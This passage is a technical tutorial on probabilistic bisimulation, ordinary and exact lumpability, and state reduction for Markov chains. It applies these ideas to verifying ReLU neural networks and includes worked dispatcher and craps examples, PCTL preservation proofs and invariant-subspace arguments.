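# Behavioural equivalences and state reduction for verifying neural networks

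## Markov chains, feedforward networks and the cost of verifying them

A behavioural equivalence relates parts of a system that behave alike in a precisely defined sense. State reduction uses such a relation to build a smaller system, with one part standing for each group of equivalent parts. Both ideas come from formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, and researchers have long applied them to systems that involve chance. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) extended them to neural networks, where proofs take a lot of computation and reducing the network may make them easier.

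### Markov chains and model checking

A finite Markov chain has a finite set of states and, for every pair of states, a probability of moving from the first to the second in one step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the chain reached it. They form the transition matrix P, where the entry P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t and every row sums to 1. States usually also have labels, such as "idle" or "failed", which record the facts relevant to the questions being asked about the chain.

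Take a sender that transmits a message over an unreliable link. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75. After a loss, the sender tries again with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives up for good. The transition matrix is:

| from / to | send | lost | delivered | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| lost | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| delivered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

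A model checker is a program that takes a model like this one, together with a property, and works out whether the property holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey some twenty-five years of such work on probabilistic systems. Users of these tools state properties in temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time, but the commonest question is easy to put in words: how likely is the chain ever to reach a certain kind of state? This is a reachability question. For the sender, let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching "failed" from state s. It is 1 for "failed" itself and 0 for "delivered", which has no way out. The other two values depend on each other:

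x(send) = 0.25 · x(lost)

x(lost) = 0.8 · x(send) + 0.2

Substituting one equation into the other gives x(send) = 0.0625 and x(lost) = 0.25, so one message in sixteen never arrives. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve such systems, which have one unknown for each state whose value is not obvious.

The sender moves in discrete steps. In a continuous-time Markov chain, each transition instead has a rate, and the chain stays in a state for an exponentially distributed time before it moves. A repair with a rate of 2 per hour takes half an hour on average. If several transitions leave the same state, the probability that a given one happens first is proportional to its rate. Engineers use these chains to model queues and hardware failures, where timing matters. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a requirement that a server take more than one second to respond with probability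 at most 0.02.

Two equations are easy to solve, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components running in parallel, because a state of the whole system has to record the state of every component. Two machines that can each be up or down have four joint states, three machines have eight, and thirty-four machines have 2³⁴, which is more than 17 billion. This is called the state explosion problem. Real models reach such sizes. The survey mentions an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on chains with more than 10¹⁰ states, which was feasible only because the models were regular enough for a compressed representation.

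Probability makes the explosion worse. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) points out that some ordinary model checking can explore states as it goes and stop early, whereas a probabilistic checker generally has to keep the entire state space in memory, along with many numerical values. The paper lists merging equivalent states as one of the remedies. For example, if the thirty-four machines are identical and independent, and the question is only how many are up, 35 states are enough.

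### Feedforward networks

A feedforward neural network is a stack of layers of neurons, each holding a number. The numbers in the input layer come from outside (pixel values, say, or sensor readings), and every later neuron computes its number from those in the layer just before. Each edge between neighbouring layers carries a weight. Each neuron after the input layer has a bias, which is a constant, and an activation function A, which is usually nonlinear. If v(s) is the value of neuron s in one layer, then the value of a neuron s′ in the next layer is

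v′(s′) = A( Σ W(s, s′) v(s) + b(s′) )

where the sum runs over all neurons s in the earlier layer, W(s, s′) is the weight on the edge from s to s′, and b(s′) is the bias. Applying this equation layer by layer turns an input vector into an output vector, and the resulting function is the network's input-output function.

The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons in a hidden layer and one output:

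h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂ + 1

The hidden neurons have weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The output neuron has two weights of 1, a bias of 1 and no nonlinearity. On the input (0.9, 0.4) the two hidden sums are 0.5 and −0.5, so h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0 and y = 1.5.

A feedforward network resembles a Markov chain in that both are graphs with numbers on the edges. But a network's weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, and nothing in the network is random. A Markov chain is also in only one state at a time, while every neuron in a network has a value on every input, and the next layer combines these values.

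### What verifying a network means

Running a network on one input takes little compute, but verifying it means proving something about every input in a region, which normally contains far too many points to try. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the task as a search for an input whose output satisfies a given property. The property usually describes the bad outcome, so finding such an input gives a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves safety.

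Many such questions concern the output range, the set of outputs that a network can produce on a given region of inputs. For the small network above, one might ask whether y can exceed 2.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Robustness is the narrower question of whether small changes to one input can change the network's decision. For an image classifier, robustness typically requires that every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε gets the same label.

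ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original verification times for the ten ACAS Xu properties ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of under two minutes per instance.

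### Why undecided ReLU units are expensive

The simplest way to bound an output is to compute an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. If both inputs of the small network are between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 1 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to show that y stays below 2.5. The true maximum is 2 because h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive, a constraint that separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ cannot express.

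The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. If a unit's sum is positive throughout the input region, the unit is active and passes the sum on. If the sum is never positive, the unit is inactive and outputs zero. In both cases the unit behaves as a linear function, which is easy to handle. A unit is unstable when the computed bounds don't determine the sign of its sum, as is the case for both hidden neurons here. A smaller input region can remove the problem. If each input varies by at most 0.1 around (0.9, 0.4), the sum for h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the sum for h₂ between −0.7 and −0.3. Then h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, so the network computes y = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and its exact output range is 1.3 to 1.7.

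For unstable units, verifiers first try a relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of ReLU with a straight-edged region that contains it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual choice. If the sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower edge is a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. On the full square, the upper edges give h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels the inputs and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, hence y ≤ 2. This bound is exact and proves the property.

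Deep networks are harder than this small one because the slack from each relaxed unit feeds into the next layer, and the final bounds may be useless. The verifier then has to use branch and bound, which picks an unstable unit and solves one subproblem in which the unit is active and another in which it is inactive. In the small network, splitting on h₁ would divide the square into the part where x₁ is larger and the part where x₂ is larger, and the network is linear on each. With many unstable units, every split can need further splits on both sides. If s units need splitting, the search tree can have 2ˢ leaves in the worst case, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. For 30 units, that is more than a billion leaves. Verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with linear safety properties, because the on-or-off choices of the units can encode problems of Boolean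 logic, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). No known method avoids exponential time on every such problem.

Verifiers do much better in practice than in the worst case. The benchmark networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, including all 18 on the largest network, the image classifier VGG16. But it settled only 123 of 200 instances on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another entrant, ACT, settled all 200.

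So the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict difficulty. Some of the VGG16 queries change a single pixel, which presumably leaves most units stable. Size still matters in some settings. Ladner and colleagues also report that a wider version of a convolutional classifier of small images raised the share of queries that timed out from 6.6% to 14.3%, though the extra width made no difference at a larger perturbation radius.

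Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, takes a network and a property and generates an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. The same property can therefore be much harder to prove for one network than for another that computes the same function. Reduction is meant to have the opposite effect, making verification easier by removing neurons. This leaves fewer units to split on, though it doesn't guarantee a faster proof.

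### Partitions and quotients

An equivalence relation is needed to specify which parts of a system to merge. Under such a relation, every element is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and two elements equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. The relation divides a set into non-overlapping classes that together cover the set, and this division is called a partition. Any partition also defines an equivalence relation, in which two elements are equivalent when they are in the same class, so the two notions are interchangeable.

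Two identical machines, each up (U) or down (D), have four joint states: UU, UD, DU and DD. The partition {UU}, {UD, DU}, {DD} groups these states by the number of machines running. Its quotient, the system with one state per class, has three states. One partition is coarser than another if every class of the other lies inside one of its own. Thus {UU, UD, DU}, {DD} is coarser than the three-class partition. Some partitions are not comparable. For example, {UU, UD}, {DU, DD} groups states by whether the first machine is up, and it is neither coarser nor finer than the three-class partition.

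State reduction seeks the coarsest partition that satisfies some condition, because without a condition the coarsest partition puts every state into one class and its quotient is useless. Suppose we want to know how soon two machines will both be down. In each step, independently of the other, a running machine fails with probability 0.1 and a broken one is repaired with probability 0.5. The states UD (first machine up, second down) and DU can be merged because the machines are interchangeable. Merging UU with them would introduce an error, because the probability that both machines are down after the next step is 0.01 from UU but 0.05 from UD, and no single value is correct for the merged state.

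Networks can contain the same kind of redundancy. If the small network had a third hidden neuron with the same incoming weights and bias as h₁, the two neurons would always have equal values. A single neuron with their combined outgoing weight could then replace both, and a verifier would have one fewer unstable unit to handle. Exact copies are the easy case of a more general problem, which is to determine when two parts of a system can be treated as one without changing the answer.

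## Probabilistic bisimulation: merging states with equal outgoing probabilities

Two states of a Markov chain can share a class if the chain leaves both of them in the same way. What has to match is the probability of moving to each class, not to each single state. For a state s and a class C, let

P(s, C) = Σ P(s, s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′ in C. This is the post-sum of s to C, the probability that the next state after s lies in C. An equivalence relation on the states is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two equivalent states have the same labels and the same post-sum to every class. Larsen and Skou (1991), in *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing*, introduced the relation for processes that respond to actions. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives this version for labelled Markov chains.

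The definition is best read as a test of a proposed partition, which passes if states in the same class have equal post-sums to every class. It looks circular because the partition's own classes appear in the test. The partition that puts every state in its own class always passes, so the interesting partitions are coarser. Two states are bisimilar if at least one probabilistic bisimulation relates them.

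A coarsest probabilistic bisimulation always exists. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are probabilistic bisimulations. We define a new relation in which s and t are equivalent if a chain of states connects them, with each state related to the next by R₁ or R₂. Every class of the new relation is a union of R₁ classes and also a union of R₂ classes, so all states in a chain have the same label and the same post-sum to each class. The new relation is therefore also a probabilistic bisimulation. Joining all probabilistic bisimulations this way gives the coarsest one, whose classes are exactly the groups of bisimilar states. Algorithms can find it efficiently.

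### A four-state chain and its quotient

Suppose a dispatcher (state 1) sends a job to one of two servers (states 2 and 3). Each server finishes the job with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns it to the dispatcher. Only state 4 has a label, "done".

| from / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

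The partition {1}, {2, 3}, {4} passes the check. States 2 and 3 both have post-sums of 0.5 to {1}, 0 to {2, 3} and 0.5 to {4}, and neither has a label. The other classes have one member each, so they need no checking. No coarser partition passes: state 4 has its own label, and state 1 has post-sum 0 to {4}, where the servers have 0.5. The quotient takes its transition probabilities from the post-sums:

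| from / to | {1} | {2, 3} | {4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {4} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The quotient preserves the probability that the job is done within two steps of leaving the dispatcher. In the original chain, the job can go through either server, so the probability is 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.5. In the quotient there is one path, with probability 1 · 0.5 = 0.5.

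Within four steps, the original chain has four further paths, one for each sequence of two servers that the job can visit. Their probabilities are 0.015625 (server 2 twice), 0.046875 (2 then 3), 0.046875 (3 then 2) and 0.140625 (3 twice), which add up to 0.25. With the shorter paths, the total is 0.75. In the quotient, a single path again replaces the four. Its probability is 1 · 0.5 · 1 · 0.5 = 0.25, so the total is also 0.75.

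States 2 and 3 have identical rows in the matrix, but bisimilar states need not. Katoen's example is the dice game craps. The player rolls two dice and wins at once with 7 or 11, or loses with 2, 3 or 12. Any other total becomes the "point", and the player keeps rolling until the point comes up again, which wins, or a 7 comes up, which loses. The chain has nine states: the start, six possible points, "won" and "lost". With a point of 4, each roll wins with probability 1/12, loses with probability 1/6 and otherwise leaves the player at point 4. A point of 10 has the same probabilities of winning and losing, but otherwise the player stays at point 10. The rows therefore differ, because the probability that the next state is point 4 is 3/4 from point 4 and 0 from point 10. But both states have post-sum 3/4 to the class {4, 10}, so they can merge. The points 5 and 9 merge likewise, as do 6 and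 8, which leaves six states.

Larger models can shrink much more. Katoen reports that one version of a model of a group communication protocol for wireless networks shrank from 804,837 states to 35,961. Verification took 195 seconds on the original chain and 25 seconds on the reduced one, including the reduction itself. The time fell by a smaller factor than the number of states (about 8 versus 22), presumably because computing the partition also takes time.

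### Ordinary lumpability and the Markov property

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell had studied the same condition by 1960, long before its use in verification. They asked when a partition of an unlabelled chain makes the sequence of classes the chain visits a Markov chain itself. Their condition, now known as ordinary lumpability, is that any two states in the same class have the same post-sum to each class. A probabilistic bisimulation on a labelled chain is therefore an ordinarily lumpable partition in which all states in a class have the same label.

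Merging states usually produces a process whose next step depends on its history as well as its current class. In the dispatcher example, suppose we merge states 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. A job that has just come back from server 3 must be at the dispatcher, so its probability of being done after the next step is 0. If it stays in the class {1, 2} for one more step, it must now be at server 2, and the probability is 0.5. The probability therefore depends on how long the job has been in the class, which no Markov chain on the classes can record.

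Equal post-sums remove the problem for every starting distribution, and the proof is short. Let Xₙ be the state after n steps and Yₙ the class that contains it. Let H be any possible history of classes up to step n, ending with Yₙ = C. For any class D,

Pr(Yₙ₊₁ = D | H) = Σ Pr(Xₙ = s | H) · P(s, D)

where the sum runs over the states s in C. The last factor needs no mention of H because the original chain is Markov. By assumption P(s, D) has the same value p(C, D) for every s in C, so it comes out of the sum. The remaining probabilities add up to 1, and the result is p(C, D). The starting distribution and the history influence only how likely each member of C is, and these likelihoods have dropped out.

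The converse holds too. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, credit Kemeny and Snell with the result that the merged process is Markov for every starting distribution if and only if the partition is ordinarily lumpable. The condition is necessary because a chain that starts in s moves to D on its first step with probability P(s, D), while a chain that starts in another member t of the same class does so with probability P(t, D). One transition matrix on the classes can be right in both cases only if the two probabilities are equal. For some starting distributions, though, the merged process can be Markov even when the post-sums differ.

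In continuous time, the post-sum adds rates instead of probabilities. Romanello and colleagues require equality only for classes other than the states' own, since a move within a class doesn't change the quotient's state. In discrete time this would make no difference, because each row of the transition matrix sums to 1, so two states with equal probabilities of moving to every other class also have equal probabilities of staying in their own.

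### When no experiment can tell two states apart

Larsen and Skou reached the condition in a different way. They wanted to count two processes as equal if no experiment could distinguish them. van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, describe the setting as a black box with buttons. The tester can't see the internal state. When the tester presses a button, the process either refuses the action and nothing happens, or moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the button.

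What counts as an experiment matters a great deal. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, use a small language of tests with three constructions:

- ω always succeeds.
- a·t presses button a and, if the process responds, continues with test t.
- ⟨t₁, t₂⟩ copies the process in its current state, runs t₁ on one copy and t₂ on the other, and succeeds if both succeed. Its probability of success is the product of the two.

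Copying lets the tester distinguish more processes. Suppose pressing button a moves one process, with probability 0.5 each, to a state where b and c both work or to a state where neither does. Pressing a moves a second process, with probability 0.5 each, to a state where only b works or to a state where only c works. Both processes stop after one further press. No sequence of buttons separates them, because in both processes a always works, a followed by b works half of the time, and so does a followed by c. But if the tester can copy the process after pressing a and try b on one copy and c on the other, both presses will work half of the time with the first process and never with the second.

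If tests can copy the current state, two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test with the same probability. Larsen and Skou proved a version of this result assuming that transition probabilities can't be arbitrarily small. Van Breugel and colleagues extended it to continuous state spaces. Their proof uses advanced topology, but Deng and Feng later found an elementary proof for finite processes.

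One direction of that proof is a routine induction on the structure of the test. For the other, suppose two states s and t pass every test with equal probability. Group all states into classes C₁, …, Cₙ by how they do on the tests. Let xᵢ be the probability of moving from s to Cᵢ after button a, minus the same probability for t. The aim is to show that every xᵢ is 0. Deng and Feng construct a test that each class either never passes or passes with its own distinct positive probability. Take the case in which every class has a positive probability aᵢ. Pressing a and then running m copies of the test succeeds equally often from s and from t, so

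a₁ᵐx₁ + a₂ᵐx₂ + … + aₙᵐxₙ = 0

for m = 1, 2, …, n. These are n linear equations in n unknowns, and because the aᵢ are distinct and positive, their only solution is x₁ = … = xₙ = 0. If some classes never pass the test, the equations settle the others first, and induction on the number of classes deals with the rest.

The tester in this theory is stronger than most real ones because it can save a system's state and try two continuations from it. Someone who can only watch the system run usually can't do this, so bisimulation can separate states that such an observer would never distinguish. Merging bisimilar states is still safe for this observer, but some states that could also be merged safely may remain separate.

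### PCTL and the properties that survive merging

Verification needs a guarantee about properties. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a temporal logic for stating them, and it is one of the logics covered by the property language of the model checker PRISM, as PRISM's *Property specification* page explains. Its formulas are true or false in a state. They combine labels with "and", "not" and an operator that bounds the probability of a set of paths. Here are two formulas about the dispatcher:

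P≥0.75( true U≤4 done )

P≥1( X P≥0.5( X done ) )

The first formula holds in a state if the job is done within four steps with probability at least 0.75. The symbol U stands for "until". A path satisfies Φ U≤n Ψ if it reaches a state where Ψ holds within n steps and Φ holds in every state before that. Without a bound, U allows any number of steps. The symbol X means "in the next state". The second formula holds in a state if the chain moves, with certainty, to a state from which the next step finishes the job with probability at least 0.5. Both formulas are true in state 1.

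Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. The proof is by induction on the size of the formula. Bisimilar states have the same labels by definition, and the cases for conjunction and negation follow directly from the induction hypothesis. For a formula about the next state, such as P≥p(X Φ), bisimilar states agree on Φ by the induction hypothesis, so the states where Φ holds form a union of equivalence classes. The probability of moving into this union is the sum of the post-sums for its classes, and bisimilar states have the same post-sum for each class.

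For the bounded until, let xₙ(s) be the probability that a path from s satisfies Φ U≤n Ψ. This is 1 if Ψ holds in s, and 0 if neither Φ nor Ψ does. With n = 0 it is also 0 wherever Ψ fails. In the remaining case,

xₙ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) xₙ(s′) = Σ P(s, C) xₙ(C)

where the first sum runs over states and the second over classes. The second equality holds because xₙ already has one value on each class, written xₙ(C). Bisimilar states have the same post-sums P(s, C), so xₙ₊₁ has one value on each class too. The unbounded until follows by letting n grow without limit.

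The same argument applies to each state and its class in the quotient, so a model checker can evaluate the formula on the smaller chain. Katoen extends the result to PCTL*, a richer logic that can also express, for example, that an event happens infinitely often.

Conversely, if two states of a Markov chain are not bisimilar, some PCTL formula is true in one and false in the other. For a finite chain, the proof starts by grouping together the states that satisfy exactly the same formulas. For any two groups, some formula is true in the first and false in the second, because PCTL formulas can be negated. For a group C, taking one such formula for each other group and joining them with "and" gives a formula Φ_C that holds only in C. If two states s and t in the same group had different post-sums to C, say P(s, C) = p and P(t, C) > p, then P≤p(X Φ_C) would be true in s and false in t, which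 contradicts the fact that they satisfy the same formulas. So the post-sums are equal, and the groups form a probabilistic bisimulation.

Katoen also covers countably infinite chains, and shows that a much smaller logic is enough to separate non-bisimilar states. It has labels, "and", "or" and upper bounds on the probability of the next state, but no negation or until. *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems* (2016) shows that "or" without "and" is enough for processes with buttons. States that satisfy the same formulas are guaranteed to be bisimilar only if the model is purely probabilistic. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) considers automata whose states can also offer choices with no probabilities attached. Bisimilar states still satisfy the same PCTL formulas, but some states that satisfy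 the same formulas are not bisimilar.

So for Markov chains, no coarser partition preserves the truth of every PCTL formula, though a user who cares about only one formula may be able to merge more states. Even a small difference in probability can also prevent a merge. If server 3 finished the job with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5, the formula P≤0.5(X done) would be true for server 2 and false for server 3, and the two could no longer be merged. Approximate versions of bisimulation tolerate such small differences.

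### Why the labels matter

Without labels, all states of any Markov chain are bisimilar. If they are all put in a single class, each state moves into that class with total probability 1, because every row of the matrix sums to 1. The quotient is a correct Markov chain, but it is useless because it has only one state, which moves to itself forever. Katoen's lecture describes bisimilarity as the coarsest lumpable partition, which is true only among partitions that put states with different labels in different classes.

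Van Breugel and colleagues point out that, in the black-box setting, all processes would be bisimilar if none ever refused an action, because the tester learns something only when a button fails to work. In a Markov chain, which has no buttons, the labels play the same role by providing the differences that an observer can see, and the post-sums carry these differences back to earlier states.

How much a chain shrinks therefore depends on the choice of labels. In craps, someone who wants to know only how long a game lasts can replace "won" and "lost" with one label, "over". The two final states then merge, and the quotient has five states instead of six. The three pairs of points stay separate because a roll ends the game with probability 9/36 from points 4 and 10, 10/36 from 5 and 9, and 11/36 from 6 and 8. In the dispatcher example, a label on server 2 alone would undo the only merger.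 It makes sense to keep only the labels that the property mentions.

### What the quotient no longer records

The quotient does not show which member of a class the chain is in. One step after leaving the dispatcher, the job is at server 2 with probability 0.25 and at server 3 with probability 0.75, but the quotient contains only the total of 1. Romanello and colleagues state that, for continuous-time chains that settle into an equilibrium, the equilibrium probability of each class is the sum of its members' probabilities. The quotient again gives only the sum, and recovering the individual probabilities requires further information, such as equal incoming rates, which make the members of a class equally likely in equilibrium.

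The quotient also loses individual paths. If an engineer wants to see how a job can take exactly four steps, the quotient has only a single path with probability 0.25. It doesn't show that more than half of this probability comes from jobs that visited server 3 twice.

Some equivalences merge more states by preserving less behaviour. Weak bisimulation ignores the number of steps between changes of label. As Jansen explains in *Exercises*, steps that leave the labels unchanged count as invisible, and only the probabilities of the eventual visible changes have to agree. Such relations are called stutter-insensitive because repeating a label does not affect them. In the dispatcher example, weak bisimulation merges states 1, 2 and 3, leaving two states, because "done" is the only label and the job reaches it with probability 1 from all three.

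Weak bisimulation does not generally preserve formulas that use the next-step operator X. The formula P≥0.5(X done) is true at both servers and false at the dispatcher, so no quotient that merges these three states can preserve it. For Markov chains, *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* gives PCTL without X as the logic that matches weak bisimulation. Step bounds must also be excluded, because "within one step" could be used in place of X. The two-state quotient can show that the job is eventually done, but it does not preserve the probabilities of 0.5 within two steps and 0.75 within four. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) treats the ordinary and weak relations together and gives logical characterisations for both discrete and continuous time.

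Ignoring step counts doesn't always produce a smaller chain. In craps with separate labels for "won" and "lost", weak bisimulation merges only the three pairs of points. The eventual probability of winning is 1/3 from points 4 and 10, 2/5 from 5 and 9, 5/11 from 6 and 8, and 244/495 from the start, so the three pairs and the start can be distinguished without counting rolls.

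## Exact lumpability: merging states with equal incoming rates

Ordinary lumpability compares the ways out of two states, while exact lumpability compares the ways in. For a class C and a state s, let

P(C, s) = Σ P(s′, s)

where the sum runs over all states s′ in C. This is the pre-sum of s from C. It can exceed 1, because it adds probabilities that belong to different starting states. A partition is exactly lumpable if any two states in the same class have the same pre-sum from every class, including their own. In continuous time, the pre-sum adds rates. Romanello and colleagues credit the notion to Paul Schweitzer, who introduced it in 1984. Peter Buchholz studied it together with ordinary lumpability in 1994. In verification it usually goes by the name of backward bisimulation, and ordinary lumpability then corresponds to forward bisimulation.

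### Even dispatch to unequal servers

Suppose the dispatcher (state 1) now picks each server with probability 0.5. Server 2 always finishes the job and server 3 always returns it. State 4 again has the label "done".

| from / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The partition {1}, {2, 3}, {4} is exactly lumpable, because states 2 and 3 both have pre-sum 0.5 from {1} and 0 from the other two classes, and the remaining classes have one member each. It is not ordinarily lumpable, because the post-sum to {4} is 1 for state 2 and 0 for state 3. In the earlier dispatcher chain, the servers behaved identically but received jobs with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, so merging them was an ordinary lumping but not an exact one.

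Members of a class can now have different post-sums, so the quotient uses the average. For classes C and D and any state t in D, its transition probability is

p(C, D) = (1/|C|) Σ P(s, D) = (|D|/|C|) · P(C, t)

where the sum runs over the states s in C, and |C| is the number of states in C. The two expressions agree because each of the |D| members of D has the same pre-sum from C. In the example, the average of 1 and 0 gives {2, 3} a probability of 0.5 of moving to {4}, and it moves to {1} with probability 0.5 too. State 1 moves to {2, 3} with probability 2 · 0.5 = 1. This is the same three-state quotient that the earlier dispatcher chain produced.

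### Any starting point, or the probability of every state

Because the two chains share a quotient, it is easy to compare what the two kinds of merger guarantee:

| probability | identical servers, uneven dispatch | unequal servers, even dispatch | from the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| done one step after server 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| done one step after server 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| at server 2 one step after the dispatcher | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 (half of 1) |
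| at server 3 one step after the dispatcher | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 (half of 1) |

With identical servers, the quotient gives the right probability of finishing from any starting state, but it doesn't give the probability that the job is at each server. With even dispatch, it gives the right probability for each server, but not when the job is known to start at server 2 or known to start at server 3. The probabilities are right if the job is equally likely to start at either server.

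In general, an exact quotient needs a starting distribution that is class-constant, meaning that all members of a class have the same probability. Exact lumpability then keeps the distribution class-constant. If each state in class C has probability π_C now, the probability of state t after one step is

Σ π_C · P(C, t)

where the sum runs over the classes. Equal pre-sums make this the same for every t in a class. Learning which class the chain is in doesn't upset the balance, because it only rules out whole classes and rescales the rest. So after any history of classes, the members of the current class are still equally likely, and the merged process is a Markov chain. To get the probability of a single state, one divides the probability of its class by the size of the class.

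In *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems*, Feret, Koeppl and colleagues (2010) use the term weak lumpability for mergers that are sound only for some starting distributions. They study protein signalling in cells, where a modeller may want to recover the behaviour of individual molecular species from a merged model.

A chain that starts in a single state meets the starting condition if that state is the only member of its class, as the dispatcher is here. Von Büttner (2014), in *Probabilistic Backward Bisimulation on Interactive Markov Chains*, ensures this by giving the initial state a unique label.

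### Which formulas survive

States 2 and 3 satisfy different PCTL formulas. For example, P≥1(X done) is true in state 2 and false in state 3. The quotient merges them into one state, from which the probability of being done after the next step is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0.

Sproston and Donatelli (2006), in *Backward Bisimulation in Markov Chain Model Checking*, examined this problem for continuous-time chains and Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL), a continuous-time relative of PCTL. They found that backward bisimulation does not preserve some simple CSL properties but still works for a practically significant class of other CSL properties. According to von Büttner, this class consists of the formulas that don't nest one probability or long-run operator inside another. For these formulas, the probability in a merged state is the average over its members.

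Nesting causes errors even when the chain starts at the dispatcher. The formula P≥1( X P≥0.5( X done ) ) is true in state {1} of the quotient. In the even-dispatch chain it is false in state 1, because half of the jobs go to server 3, where the inner formula is false. An inner formula has to be evaluated in each state separately, but the quotient has only the average over the merged states. Without nesting, the answer is correct. For example, P≥0.75( true U≤4 done ) holds at the dispatcher in both chains and in the quotient.

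Sproston and Donatelli also identified properties for which merged states need not have equal labels, so classes can be larger. Extending backward bisimulation to models with nondeterministic choices has been less successful. Von Büttner found that the quotient of such a model does not generally preserve the probability of reaching a goal within a time limit, the expected time to reach it, or long-run averages.

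### Two invariant subspaces

If a distribution is a row vector π, the distribution one step later is πP. Each of the two conditions means that multiplying any vector in a certain subspace by P gives a vector in the same subspace.

For exact lumpability, the subspace consists of the class-constant vectors. Equal pre-sums keep these vectors class-constant, as shown above. Conversely, the vector that is 1 on a class C and 0 elsewhere has entry P(C, t) at t after one step, so it stays class-constant only if the members of each class have equal pre-sums from C.

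For ordinary lumpability, the subspace consists of the vectors whose entries sum to zero on every class. Two distributions with the same class totals differ by such a vector. If the subspace is invariant, they still have the same class totals after one step, so the next class totals depend only on the current ones. Invariance also implies the condition on post-sums. Let s and t be in the same class, and take the vector with 1 at s, −1 at t and 0 elsewhere. After one step, its total on a class D is P(s, D) − P(t, D), which must be zero if the subspace is invariant.

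Michel and Siegle (2025), in *Formal error bounds for the state space reduction of Markov chains*, give a more general condition for recovering every state's probability. Let Π be the transition matrix of the reduced chain. Let A be a matrix with one row per class, which specifies how to divide the probability of that class among its members. The reduced chain then makes no error at any step if

ΠA = AP

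and the starting distribution is already divided as A prescribes. The equation means that taking a reduced step and then dividing gives the same result as dividing first and then taking a step of the original chain. In the even-dispatch chain, A gives each server half, and both products have the rows (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

Exact lumpability is the case of equal shares, but unequal shares can also satisfy the equation. For example, shares of 0.25 and 0.75 satisfy it in the chain with identical servers. If the job starts at the dispatcher, we can therefore use these shares to recover the probability of each server in this chain too.

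The subspace arguments don't require the entries of P to be probabilities, so they also work for matrices with negative weights. This helps explain how Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024) could use exact lumpability and a proportional variant to merge neurons in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*.

### The diagonal of a rate matrix

In continuous time, the entry q(s, t) of the rate matrix Q is the rate from s to t when s and t differ. The diagonal entry q(s, s) is minus the exit rate of s, the total rate of leaving it. If p(s) is the current probability of s, the probability of t changes at the rate Σₛ p(s) q(s, t), where the diagonal term accounts for what t loses.

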